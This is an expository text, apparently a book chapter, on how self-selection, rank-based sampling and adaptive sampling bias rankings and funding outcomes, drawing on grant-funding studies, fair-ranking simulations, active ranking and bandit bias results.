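Still others come back eagerly because they won. Winning can make people more confident and give them good reason to expect that the next committee will favour them. Giving up and coming back eagerly both add to loop strength, because they make the chance of taking part depend on the last result. Never entering doesn't add to loop strength, because it happens before there is any result, but the pattern can persist for years if each new group of students sees that few people like them have won.

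### Just above and just below the line

Merton noted that the French Academy has only 40 seats, so it always leaves out people as good as some of its members. Any competition with a fixed budget likewise rejects applicants as good as some of the winners, which lets researchers measure the effect of winning without running an experiment. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this approach to study the main source of grants for young scientists in the Netherlands, which had given €2.4 billion to 3,660 people since 2000.

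In that programme committees score the proposals and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. The last applicant to get a grant and the first to miss out have almost the same score, and a slightly different reviewer could have reversed them. If the score is $r$, the cut-off is $c$ and $Y$ is some later outcome, such as winning another grant, the effect of winning is the jump in the average outcome at the cut-off:

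$$\text{effect} = \lim_{r \downarrow c} E[Y \mid r] \; - \; \lim_{r \uparrow c} E[Y \mid r]$$

Skill should change smoothly with the score, so it can't produce a sudden jump in later funding at the cutoff for winning a grant. A regression discontinuity design relies on this and compares applicants just above and below the cutoff. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners of an early-career grant with the two highest-ranked losers and found a gap in later funding. They found no significant differences between neighbouring ranks where both applicants had won or both had lost.

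Later, 26% of the narrow winners won the programme's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Excluding the €250,000 early-career grant itself, the winners had received on average €40,000 more than the losers from four large Dutch and European grants after four years, and about €180,000 more after eight. That €180,000 equals 40% of the gap between the best and worst applicants in the whole ranking. By 2018, 28% of the winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers.

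Part of the gap came from the losers' own decisions. Among the narrow winners 59% applied for the mid-career grant, but only 40% of the narrow losers did, and the researchers found that the losers had not left academia or the country more often. To see how much this matters, one can split the chance of winning again into two factors:

$$P(\text{wins again}) = P(\text{applies}) \times P(\text{wins} \mid \text{applies})$$

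The share who won is the share who applied times the applicants' success rate, which is 40% × 25% = 10% for the narrow losers and 59% × 44% = 26% for the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won, closing 30% of the gap. If the winners had applied as rarely as the losers and kept their 44% success rate, about 18% would have won, closing 52% of it. Not applying therefore explains roughly a third to a half of the gap, and the rest comes from the difference in applicants' success rates. This assumes that the losers who didn't apply would have done as well as those who did. If they were weaker, not applying explains less.

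Committees may have chosen the earlier winners more often because reviewers took the first grant as a sign of quality, which would be the effect Merton described. The early grant did not visibly improve the winners' research, since publications, citations and the h-index (a combined measure of the two) showed no jump at the cut-off, either before or after the award. But winners also had more time and money to prepare the next proposal, and Bol and colleagues could not rule out that the winners' proposals were better.

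A later comparison of 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada, Luxembourg, Austria and Britain yields a smaller effect. Among all applicants, 26% of those who had won early-career funding won later funding, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among those close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the raw gap reflects differences between the applicants. For this group, the estimate also leaves about a 9% chance that winning did not help.

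In these records, earlier winners' advantage comes almost entirely from applying again more often. A statistical model that infers each applicant's quality from citations and review scores estimates that, after five years, 36% of funded applicants of average quality had applied again, against 29% of unfunded ones. Reviewers did not give earlier winners higher scores. If anything, they gave slightly lower ones, although that result depends on the model's assumptions.

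The effect varies between funders. In Luxembourg, where the main funder encourages follow-up applications, 46% of narrow winners won a later grant, compared with 14% of narrow losers. At Canada's health research agency, narrow losers did better, by 50% to 38%, though that difference may be chance. These records have two weaknesses that the Dutch ones don't. Most of the programmes have no strict cut-off, so which applicants were close to the line is an estimate. The records also don't track people across funders, so someone who was rejected in Vienna and then applied in Brussels looks like a dropout.

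### Near-misses who kept going

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) reports what seems to be the opposite. It compares young scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health with those who narrowly missed one. The near-miss scientists who stayed in the competition went on to write more highly cited papers than the narrow winners, and the paper concludes that an early failure can make those who persist stronger.

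Dropout might explain the difference. If the weaker losers leave and the weaker winners stay, the remaining losers will be better on average even if nobody learned from failing. To check, the researchers removed the least-cited winners until the same proportion remained in both groups. The near-miss group still did better, so they judged that dropout could not explain the whole difference.

This check can fail when some of the best winners don't reapply. Suppose 100 winners and 100 losers have citation scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and neither winning nor losing changes anyone's work. If 60 winners reapply regardless of their scores but only the 40 best losers do, the returning winners average 50 and the returning losers 80. Removing the 20 weakest returning winners raises their average to about 67, still 13 points below the losers' average. If every winner had reapplied, the check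 would have removed the whole gap, because the 40 best winners also average 80.

The pooled records from the six funders fit the dropout explanation. Among applicants near the funding line who reapplied, the papers that losers wrote between their two applications had 6.35 times the average citations for their field, against 3.90 times for winners. But when applicants who never reapplied are included, winners and losers have similar citation rates after the decision. The reapplying losers also had somewhat higher citation rates before they lost (4.79 against 4.24), but the difference is not significant. Rejected scientists seem to reapply mainly when their work is going well, while funded ones reapply regardless.

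Failure may still motivate some people. The Dutch study covers everyone who just missed a grant, whereas the American one covers those who persisted, so the whole group can lose a lot on average while those who persist do very well. A ranking that contains only those who persisted will overstate the benefits of failure.

### When the judges leave

Self-selection can also skew a ranking built from volunteers' votes. Voters who dislike what they see may stop voting, and the ranking then reflects the taste of those who remain. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models this process for recommender systems.

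Their model has two groups of users, a larger one with popular tastes and a smaller one with niche tastes. The system guesses each visitor's group from a set of measured features and recommends items to match. It learns from every visit, so a group that visits more has more influence on its guesses. Visitors who get a good recommendation become more likely to return, and those who get a bad one become less likely. Let $p_g$ be group *g*'s share of the population, $a_g$ the chance that its members turn up, and $h_g$ the proportion of them that the system classifies correctly. Then on average

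$$\frac{da_g}{dt} = p_g\,a_g\,(2h_g - 1)$$

as long as $a_g$ stays between 0 and 1. A group's attendance grows if the system is right about it more than half the time and shrinks otherwise. The researchers assume that users change their habits slowly, while the system adjusts quickly to whoever is visiting at the moment.

The two groups can't both disappear, because the system would have to do worse than random guessing on each of them while it is learning to do better. The niche group can disappear alone. Rearranged, the condition for it to start shrinking while the popular group grows is

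$$p\,a_1\,c > (1-p)\,a_2\,m$$

Here $p$ is the popular group's share of the population, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the attendance rates of the popular and niche groups. $c$ measures how much the two groups' typical features resemble each other, and $m$ measures how distinctive the niche group's features are, both adjusted for how much individuals vary. The left side is the influence of the popular group's visits on the system's guesses about niche users, and the right side is the influence of niche users' own visits. As niche users leave, $a_2$ falls and the right side shrinks, which tends to push out more of them. The group vanishes completely only if this imbalance persists until $a_2$ reaches zero, and the researchers derive a separate condition for that.

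If the groups have opposite features, $c$ is negative, the inequality never holds and both groups stay, however unequal their sizes. If the features overlap, both groups can stay only if the population is balanced within certain limits. Bias can also arise without a majority. In one simulation, each group made up half the population, and the niche group still left because its features were harder to recognise.

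Rising attendance early on can also mislead organisers. In another simulation with equal groups, niche users would at first leave only if the popular group's share exceeded 53%, so attendance rose in both groups. But the popular group's attendance rose faster, the threshold fell to 49%, and the niche group then left permanently.

Shashidhar and colleagues also analyzed about 410 million interactions from a commercial music service. Roughly half of the listeners who mostly chose niche music went 30 days without using the service, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. The model, when fitted to these listeners, predicted that the niche group would leave. The evidence is consistent with their mechanism but does not prove that poor recommendations drove people away, since fans of niche music may have had other reasons to leave.

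The same departures would change a ranking built from comparisons. Suppose 60% of judges prefer A and vote for it 80% of the time, while the other 40% prefer B and vote for A 20% of the time. A then wins 56% of the votes, a lead of 0.24 on the BTL scale. If half of B's supporters leave, A wins 65% of the votes and its lead grows to 0.62, although neither competitor has changed.

### Is the Matthew effect a kind of self-selection?

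For grants, the funding studies support Ahnert and colleagues' view that eagerness to compete again is a form of the Matthew effect. Winners applied more often than equally good losers, and this difference accounts for nearly all of the Matthew effect in the six funders' records.

However, the claim also requires that taking part more often be rewarded. Grants add up, so a scientist who applies twice has two chances of getting money and loses little by failing. A win ratio or a BTL fit does not reward participation in this way, so eager winners gain mainly because discouraged losers never correct their early bad luck.

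In other cases the Matthew effect doesn't depend on the winner's choices. Readers gave Merton's laureates too much credit without the laureates applying for anything, and the Kickstarter projects attracted donors because of a gift their creators hadn't asked for. Even in the Dutch competition, half or more of the effect seems to have come from how well people did when they applied, so a funder that persuaded every loser to reapply would still have to deal with that part.

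Self-selection can also occur without a Matthew effect. Students who never apply for a scholarship are not reacting to a past result, and the Xbox players who stopped playing to protect their ratings did so because they had succeeded. The rank-based sampling that Ahnert and colleagues use to represent both popularity bias and self-selection covers neither group, because it leaves nobody out and always favours the leaders.

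## What happens to accuracy when the leaders are sampled more often

When competitors drop out after an early loss, the organiser has little evidence of how good they were. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, the published version of *Fair Pairs*, Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026) used simulations to measure how much this reduces accuracy and which competitors it affects. Ferrara (2026) reprints the study in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* and notes that uneven sampling can distort a ranking even if the judges are fair, because competitors who rarely take part are less likely to place well, whatever their quality.

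### Three ways of choosing who takes part

The 400 simulated competitors form two groups of 200, with skill scores drawn from the same normal distribution. Judges see one group accurately and underrate the other, some members more than others. The researchers chose the settings so that the stronger of two competitors wins 75% of the time on average, and a member of the favoured group beats a member of the disadvantaged group 75% of the time. If both figures are averages over all possible pairs, skill has a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the BTL scale, and the bias lowers the disadvantaged group's perceived scores by about 1.6 points on average. With a bias this severe, even a method that recovered the perceived order perfectly would put only about 50 members of the disadvantaged group in the top half of the ranking, compared with 100 if it ranked by skill.

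The schedule is the same as before, with 80 competitors paired at random in each of 500 rounds. The researchers ran ten trials with each of three sampling schemes.

Under random sampling, everyone is equally likely to be chosen and takes part about 100 times. Oversampling gives 75% of the places to the disadvantaged group, as an organiser might do to make up for discrimination. Members of that group then take part about 150 times each, and the others about 50 times.

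Rank-based sampling creates the feedback loop because the program re-estimates the ranking as results come in and uses it to set the chances for the next round. With chances proportional to $e^{3x}$, as in the earlier example of exponential sampling, a competitor that stays first takes part in about 63% of rounds, and one that stays last in about 3%. Over 500 rounds they get roughly 300 and 15 comparisons, so the error of the last-placed competitor's score is more than four times that of the first-placed competitor's. The top half of the ranking fills about 82% of the places in the comparisons.

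### Two yardsticks

Ahnert (2024) used the example of choosing an *Elferrat*, the council of eleven that presides over a German carnival, in *Fair Sampling for Global Ranking Recovery*, the master's thesis behind the study. He argued that a fair choice should represent both groups equally and be equally accurate for both. The study has a measure for each aim.

The measure of accuracy is the group-conditioned weighted Kemeny distance. It looks at every pair of competitors that includes at least one member of group $G$ and checks whether the ranking has the pair in the right order. Each pair counts by the square of its difference in skill, so swapping two near-equals costs little. If $P_G$ is the set of these pairs and $W_G$ the set of those in the wrong order, the error is

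$$D_G = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in W_G}(\theta_i-\theta_j)^2}{\sum_{(i,j)\in P_G}(\theta_i-\theta_j)^2}}$$

The result is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a completely reversed one. A random order gets about 0.71. The error difference is the disadvantaged group's error minus the favoured group's.

Suppose A, from the favoured group, has a skill score of 3, and B and C, from the disadvantaged group, have scores of 2 and 0. The squared differences are 1 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 4 for B and C.

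| Recovered order | Pair in the wrong order | Error for A's group | Error for B and C's group | Error difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | B and C | 0 | √(4/14) = 0.53 | +0.53 |
| B, A, C | A and B | √(1/10) = 0.32 | √(1/14) = 0.27 | −0.05 |

Swapping B and C in the ranking counts as a mistake only for their own group, but swapping A and B counts for both groups, and the error difference is then small.

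Exposure measures representation. It gives each place a value that falls quickly at first and then slowly, as readers' attention does, and averages the values over a group:

$$\text{Exposure}_G = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\frac{1}{\log_2(r_i+2)}$$

If $r_i$ is 0 for first place, first place is worth 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and 400th about 0.12. The exposure difference is again the disadvantaged group's figure minus the other's. Exposure does not depend on skill, so the orders A, B, C and A, C, B have the same exposure difference. Exposure differences are numerically small in a long ranking. If the favoured group took the top half of the 400 places, the difference would be only about −0.05.

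### Who bears the error

Only rank-based sampling made the ranking less accurate for the disadvantaged group than for the favoured group. Ahnert and colleagues explain that the bias keeps disadvantaged members out of the top places, so they get fewer comparisons. With the $e^{3x}$ rule and the perceived order, an average member of this group would take part about 60 times in 500 rounds, compared with 140 for an average member of the favoured group. Their comparisons also provide less information, because their opponents are mostly leaders and the matches are lopsided.

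Random sampling and oversampling had very little effect on the error difference, but biased verdicts may still hurt one group more than the other. When a judge's bias puts a weaker member of the favoured group above a stronger member of the disadvantaged one, the mistake adds to both groups' error under the Kemeny distance. Because the groups are equally large and equally skilled, their errors can differ only if the order within one group is less accurate than the order within the other, as happens with rank-based sampling.

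Gorantla and Ahmadian (2024), in *Fair Active Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, define a competitor's error as the largest skill gap between it and any weaker competitor ranked above it, so when two competitors are in the wrong order, the error counts only for the stronger one. Under this measure, most errors caused by bias would be assigned to the disadvantaged group, whatever the sampling scheme.

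Their work also shows why representation and accuracy need to be measured separately. In one example, a ranking has six majority members and three minority members, with consecutive skill scores 0.09 apart. Every three consecutive places contain two majority members and one minority member, which looks perfectly proportional. Yet each minority member is ranked below a majority member who is one step weaker, so the minority's errors add up to 0.27 and the majority's to 0. Another ranking of the same nine has the same largest error but divides the errors equally between the groups. In Gorantla and Ahmadian's experiments, an algorithm that knew who belonged to which group needed far fewer comparisons than one that didn't, and it had a lower error for every group.

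### Why oversampling pushes a group to both ends

With RankCentrality, oversampling moved members of the disadvantaged group to both ends of the ranking. The group's average place was still lower than the other group's, but the difference in exposure temporarily disappeared. Oversampling produced the same temporary gain in exposure with David's Score.

David's Score produces this pattern because it adds up results over opponents. After 500 rounds, an oversampled competitor has met about 120 different opponents, while a member of the other group has met about 46. The gap closes as everyone meets everyone else. RankCentrality does not add up results this way, but Ahnert and colleagues report the same pattern for it without deriving it.

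This spread greatly raises the group's average exposure, even though the ranking may be no closer to the competitors' true skill. If one member of the group moves from 200th place to first, its exposure rises by 0.87, while another that drops from 200th to last loses less than 0.02.

The size of the effect depends on the strength of the bias, the number of comparisons and the size of the groups. With RankCentrality, if the disadvantaged group makes up less than 45% or more than 55% of the population, only schemes that give that group over 80% or under 20% of places can offset the bias. An organiser who doesn't know the size of the bias can't choose the right rate.

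### Recovery methods that know the groups

Since verdicts depend on perceived scores, a recovery method can't separate bias from skill without outside information, and David's Score, RankCentrality and GNNRank have none. GNNRank is a neural network trained on the comparison graph. It builds on the idea that competitors who win about equally often against the same opponents should rank close together. Under random sampling, it was little better than David's Score, which takes far less computing. Under rank-based sampling, it had the lowest error and the smallest error difference of the three, perhaps because it can place a competitor with few results by its resemblance to others.

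PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, follows a random walk along links and usually restarts from a random page 15% of the time. In a comparison graph, the links lead from losers to winners. *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2020) changes the walk so that a chosen group receives a fixed share of the total score. It adds the assumption that the two groups deserve equal totals.

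Suppose a competitor has lost to four members of the favoured group and one of the disadvantaged group, and each group should receive half of the total score. The walk moves to each of the five winners with probability 1/8, which gives the favoured group its half. It jumps with the remaining probability of 3/8 to members of the disadvantaged group, even if they have never met this competitor. In the variant that Ahnert and colleagues used, members with a higher ordinary PageRank get more of these jumps. Every step, including a restart, lands in the disadvantaged group with probability one half, so the group's total share is exactly one half.

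When the simulations included bias, this method had the lowest overall error of any method without re-ranking, and kept the error difference small even under rank-based sampling. But it ordered items within each group less accurately than RankCentrality, and slightly over-represented the disadvantaged group at the top, which can happen even when groups have equal shares of the total score.

Later work extends this idea. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (2025) sets a target share for each group and changes the weights of existing links to approach it. *FairRARI* (2026) treats several definitions of group fairness as constraints in one optimisation problem and is guaranteed to find the best solution.

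*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Bonchi and colleagues, 2017), by contrast, corrects a finished ranking. It compares the number of protected-group members near the top with the number expected if each place were filled by tossing a coin that picks the group with probability *p*. If coin tosses would produce a number that low no more than 10% of the time, the ranking needs another protected member. With *p* = 0.5, the top four must include at least one protected member, the top seven at least two and the top ten at least three, before correcting for testing many places at once. The algorithm fills the list from the top, taking the best remaining protected competitor when the minimum requires one and otherwise the best remaining competitor from either group.

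With a target *p* of 0.5, FA\*IR guarantees the disadvantaged group only three of the first ten places. This may be why Ahnert and colleagues got their best results with *p* above 0.5. FA\*IR never changes the order within a group, so it can't correct the ordering errors that rank-based sampling causes among the disadvantaged group's members. The researchers also tried EPIRA, which makes the fewest swaps needed to bring the groups' exposure close enough together.

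| Method, with bias present | Disadvantaged group's exposure | Error difference under rank-based sampling | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's Score, RankCentrality | Too low, except for a time with oversampling | Higher for the disadvantaged group | Higher than GNNRank's under rank-based sampling |
| GNNRank | Too low | Smallest of the methods that ignore groups | Lowest of the methods that ignore groups under rank-based sampling |
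| Fairness-Aware PageRank | Slightly too high | Small | Lowest without re-ranking |
| GNNRank, then FA\*IR | Close to equal | Not corrected | Lowest of all, especially under rank-based sampling |
| Re-ranking with EPIRA | Close to equal | Not corrected | No improvement |

Re-ranking with FA\*IR reduced the overall error because the simulated groups were equally skilled. Moving members of the disadvantaged group up the ranking therefore usually brought them closer to their true places.

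### The test on photographs

To check the results on real human judgments, Ahnert and colleagues needed competitors with known true scores. They used a public collection of 9,150 photographs of faces, mostly of actors. Paid workers had compared 250,249 pairs of these photographs and chosen the older person in each. Age stands in for skill, and the bias is that people judge women to be younger than men of the same age.

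Many of the age and gender labels in the collection were wrong, so the researchers used software to estimate both from the faces, matched the photographs to the actors named in the captions and looked up their dates of birth. In the remaining 6,123 photographs, the women were younger on average than the men. Since the fairness measures assume equal groups, the researchers kept equal numbers of women and men of each age, for a final set of 2,403 women and 2,403 men.

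David's Score, RankCentrality and GNNRank all over-represented men at the top and had a higher error for women, as the simulations had suggested. But GNNRank was no longer better than the others, even under rank-based sampling. Fairness-Aware PageRank over-represented women at the top, and its error was higher than that of the other three methods, both overall and for women.

One of several reasons the researchers give is that the bias was much weaker. In the photographs, men won 62.7% of comparisons with women, odds of about 1.7 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the simulations. With less bias to correct, the flaws of a method designed for web pages became more visible. In another paper reprinted in Ferrara's thesis, Balestra, Ferrara and Müller rejected Fairness-Aware PageRank for combining several rankings into one, partly because it does not let the walk stay where it is. RankCentrality needs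 this because the walk should stay longer at a competitor that rarely loses.

The other reason is that there were fewer comparisons. Workers judged each pair in the collection only once, and the collection covers about 0.6% of all possible pairs, compared with more than 20% in the simulations with random sampling. This may also explain why GNNRank lost its advantage, since it had fewer shared opponents from which to learn which items are similar.

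Ahnert and colleagues report conflicting results for oversampling. In the text, they report that it did not reduce the under-representation of women with David's Score or RankCentrality, but in the chart's caption they report that it did. They could not include FA\*IR in this test because its software handles rankings of at most 400 items.

The photograph data are also a less direct test of the loop than the simulations. The workers had finished their comparisons before the researchers began, so rank-based sampling could only select from existing verdicts, whereas in a live competition it would prompt new comparisons of the leaders.

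### What the simulations leave out

The experiment uses one sampling rule to represent both popularity bias and self-selection, so it can't show which of the two is at work in a real ranking. The researchers also did not report results for stronger or weaker loops, so the results show that this rule harms the disadvantaged group but not how strongly a rule can favor the leaders before the harm appears.

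Pairing is always random here, whereas chess organisers often match players of similar strength. Such matching would make low-ranked competitors' games more informative than a draw full of leaders would, so rank-based sampling might do less damage.

Skill also stays fixed in the simulations, which leaves out the resources that winning can bring. The only harm to simulated competitors who rarely take part is a less accurate ranking, so the simulations may understate how much the loop harms people whose skill would have grown with more chances. The bias is fixed from the start too, so the simulations leave out judges who favour a competitor because it ranks high.

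The assumption that both groups are equally skilled matters most for the recovery methods. Fairness-Aware PageRank makes this assumption and the simulated population satisfies it, which gives the method an advantage over those that ignore groups. If the groups differed in skill, forcing their totals to be equal would introduce an error, and we can't tell from the comparison graph whether they do.

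The error measure covers the whole ranking and the exposure measure does not account for skill, so neither shows whether rank-based sampling identified the best few competitors more accurately. Ahnert and colleagues accept that greater accuracy at the top could be a reason to sample the leaders more often.

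## When favouring the leaders helps and when it misleads

A scholarship committee with 30 places needs to find the best 30 applicants. It doesn't need to know whether another applicant is 250th or 300th, so comparing the strongest applicants again may be the best use of its time. Ahnert and colleagues accept this argument but did not test it.

### The case for more comparisons at the top

The argument for favouring the leaders depends on four assumptions. The first is that only the top places affect the decision, so errors further down do not matter. The second is that the early leaders include the best competitors. The third is that close contests give more information than lopsided ones. The fourth is that the scoring model is right, so a score earned against leaders is comparable to one earned against everyone else.

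The claim about close contests follows from the standard-error formula for the BTL model, in which each comparison contributes information $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 if the favourite wins 90% of the time, so it takes almost three lopsided matches to replace one close match. Matches between leaders are close, but so are matches between two weak competitors. Information alone is therefore a reason to pair similar competitors at every level, and a reason to favour the leaders only if the lower places don't matter.

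Favouring the leaders can make their scores much more precise. Suppose there are 400 competitors with the same spread of skill as in the simulations by Ahnert and colleagues, unbiased judges and the same budget of 20,000 comparisons. Under random sampling, everyone gets about 100 comparisons, and the score of the competitor whose true place is 30th has a standard error of about 0.27. If the organiser instead gives everyone 30 comparisons and uses the rest for matches among the provisional top 100, each of those 100 gets 280 more. The standard error for the 30th competitor then falls to about 0.12, ignoring errors in the opponents' scores. For the 300 competitors who miss the cut, the standard errors are about 80% larger than under random sampling. The true 30th has about a 4% chance of being among them, and the organiser would probably never find out.

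### Active ranking

In active ranking, the results so far determine which pairs to compare next. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) works out how many comparisons this can save. It defines a competitor's strength $\tau_i$ as its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, a definition that doesn't depend on the BTL model.

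In each round of their algorithm, every undecided competitor meets one opponent drawn at random from all the others. The algorithm tracks each competitor's win ratio, with a margin of error that shrinks as results come in. It puts a competitor in the top *k* once that competitor is clearly ahead of the one currently in place *k* + 1, and rules it out once it is clearly behind the one in place *k*. Decided competitors can still be drawn as opponents, so a win ratio means the same thing in late rounds as in early ones.

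A method that chooses all its pairs in advance needs about $n \log n/(\tau_k-\tau_{k+1})^2$ comparisons to find the top *k* of *n* competitors. Active ranking needs about

$$\sum_{i\le k}\frac{1}{(\tau_i-\tau_{k+1})^2}+\sum_{i>k}\frac{1}{(\tau_k-\tau_i)^2}$$

comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. In the formula for advance planning, every competitor costs as much as the two on either side of the cut. In the active formula, each competitor costs only what its own distance from the cut requires.

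If ten competitors have evenly spaced strengths and the organiser wants the best three, choosing every comparison in advance takes about 3.5 times as many comparisons as active ranking, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 400 competitors and 30 places, the ratio is about 120. If the top *k* are all equally strong and so are all the others, nobody is easy to rule out and active ranking saves nothing. Heckel and colleagues looked at two real surveys, one on New York City's environment and one on education, in which people chose between pairs of proposals. The estimated strengths were spread out enough for active ranking to need far fewer comparisons.

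This is a different policy from rank-based sampling, although both stop wasting comparisons on clear losers. Active ranking samples by uncertainty and also stops sampling clear winners. For the ten competitors above, the two policies divide the comparisons like this, if the rank-based chances are proportional to $e^{3x}$:

| True place | Active ranking, top three wanted | Rank-based sampling |
|---|---|---|
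| 1 | 4% | 29% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 35% | 15% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |
| 6 to 10 together | 9% | 16% |

Rank-based sampling puts half its effort into two competitors who are safely in the top three and only a quarter into the two whose places are in doubt. If the organiser wanted only the single best competitor, active ranking would give 39% each to the first and second, and the two policies would be much more similar. Favouring the leaders therefore approximates active ranking fairly well when there are very few places to fill, but poorly when a committee has to fill 30.

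Heckel and colleagues also found that, if no contest is close to certain, assuming the BTL model reduces the number of comparisons by a logarithmic factor at most. When the stronger competitor almost always wins, ranking becomes much like sorting a list, and methods that exploit this can need far fewer comparisons. But these methods are fragile. In a simulation with ten competitors, the researchers replaced a growing share of the BTL win probabilities with random numbers. Two algorithms that rely on BTL-like structure soon began to pick the wrong winner often, while the active ranking algorithm stayed accurate. Neither was designed for such data, but an organiser seldom knows in advance how well the BTL model fits.

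### A tournament of ideas

Google's AI co-scientist, a team of Gemini-based AI agents that propose research hypotheses, deliberately favours the leaders. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), one agent runs an "idea tournament" that compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated scientific debates and scores them with Elo ratings. In the 2025 version, new hypotheses and those already near the top get priority for matches.

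The policy suits the task. The system can explore thousands of research directions, but the scientist using it wants a few good ones, so a mistake about the 900th hypothesis does no harm. New hypotheses also get priority, so one added late can still collect results.

However, another agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses in this tournament, so early success improves the idea itself as well as bringing it more matches. Popular creators benefit similarly from the money and practice they gain. A good hypothesis that loses its first debates by bad luck misses both the later matches and the improvements. Google DeepMind reports that research teams have used the system on problems such as antimicrobial resistance and liver fibrosis. Laboratory work of this kind can reveal that a top-ranked idea is wrong, but not that the tournament ranked a better one too low.

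### What happens to early losers

In the calculation with 400 competitors, the organiser collected 30 results for everyone before favouring anybody. Suppose that a less patient organiser drops every competitor who loses its first comparison and gives the others ten in total. A competitor with an even chance in every comparison ends with a win ratio of 0 if it loses the first. If it wins the first, it can expect 4.5 wins from the other nine, which makes a ratio of 0.55. Its expected win ratio is therefore

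$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times 0.55=0.275$$

although its true chance of winning is 0.5. The luck in any single comparison still averages out, since the competitor expects 2.75 wins from 5.5 comparisons. The ratio is too low because a bad start is the whole record of a competitor who gets one comparison, whereas nine more results dilute a good start.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove a formula for the size of this error. If $N$ is the number of comparisons a competitor gets and $\hat\mu$ is its win ratio, then

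$$\text{bias}=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{E[N]}$$

The covariance measures how strongly a high win ratio goes together with many comparisons. Here it is about 1.24. Dividing it by 5.5 and changing the sign gives a bias of −0.225, which is 0.275 minus 0.5. If the number of comparisons does not depend on the results, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) had already proved that the bias is downward for every option whenever good results lead to more sampling, under a mild condition on how the remaining options compete for attention. The bias can be larger for the better option. In one of the paper's examples, someone tries two options once each, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, or to the first option if they tie. If the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 80%, the paper's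 formulas give expected averages of 86.4% and 79.2%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 7.

In their simulations, the bias in the best option's average depended on how the rule handled uncertainty. A greedy rule, which always samples the option with the highest average so far, sometimes got stuck on an inferior option, and the best option's average stayed too low however long the run lasted. A rule that also gives some preference to options with little evidence soon removed this bias.

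The top competitor's average, by contrast, is biased upward. If 100 equally good competitors each have 25 comparisons, the one with the best record will on average have won about 75% of them. Shin and colleagues criticise Nie and colleagues for leaving the impression that averages from data gathered by favouring leaders are safely conservative, because the people who use the data often look only at the winners. Sampling leaders again helps with this problem because the extra comparisons expose leaders who were merely lucky, but it does not identify competitors who fell behind through bad luck.

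Denrell and March (2001) show in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, a paper on how organisations learn, that repeating what has worked creates a bias against alternatives that at first look worse than they are. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones as well. The bias is strongest against new and risky alternatives. In a ranking, it would apply to an erratic competitor, whose first results are more likely to be far below its usual level.

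The bias persists when the organiser samples early losers less instead of dropping them. Denrell proves this in general in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In the example above, giving early losers three comparisons instead of one raises the expected win ratio from 0.275 to 0.44, still below 0.5. Learning more slowly also helps, but Denrell and March point out that people then stay longer with alternatives that really are poor.

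### Uneven comparisons when the model is right

An uneven schedule does not by itself make a BTL fit unreliable. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) notes that most of the sharp guarantees for individual scores assume every pair is equally likely to be compared, while real schedules can be irregular and the choice of one pair can depend on others. Recent theory covers some of these cases.

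Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the schedule as given and prove that the estimates still approach the true scores if the comparison graph is well enough connected. Their bound on the error for a pair has one part that depends on how well connected the whole graph is and another that depends on the effective resistance between the two competitors, a term from electrical circuits.

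A chain of comparisons gives a less precise estimate of the gap between two competitors than several parallel routes do, just as resistors in series have a higher resistance than resistors in parallel. In the earlier example with three equal competitors, A and C had been compared only through B, and the estimated gap between them had an error of 0.57. If A and C also meet 25 times, the error falls to 0.33.

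Adding a resistor to a circuit never raises the resistance between two points. So if the BTL model is right, extra matches for the leaders should not make the other estimates worse, provided that nobody else plays fewer matches as a result. When pairs are drawn at random with unequal chances, Han and colleagues require the rarest pair to have a probability somewhat above the level at which a random graph becomes connected, which is about 1.5% for 400 competitors. An organiser can raise the leaders' probabilities above that minimum as far as the budget allows.

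*Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024) analyses a harder version of the problem, in which an adversary sees a random set of pairings and adds any others it likes. It must do so before the judges decide any matches, so the schedule can't depend on the results. Han and colleagues also assume this. Rank-based sampling uses earlier results to choose pairings, so neither analysis rules out the harm to early losers.

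### When the ranking depends on who met whom

If a single score per competitor cannot describe the results, the schedule affects what the ranking converges to, and more data doesn't help. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2025) prove this for Elo ratings in *The impact of intransitivity on the Elo rating system*. For any fixed probabilities of each pair meeting, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero, and the ratings tend towards it. But unless the true win probabilities fit the Elo model exactly, different meeting probabilities can lead to different final ratings. An earlier version, *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), leaves open how to avoid this.

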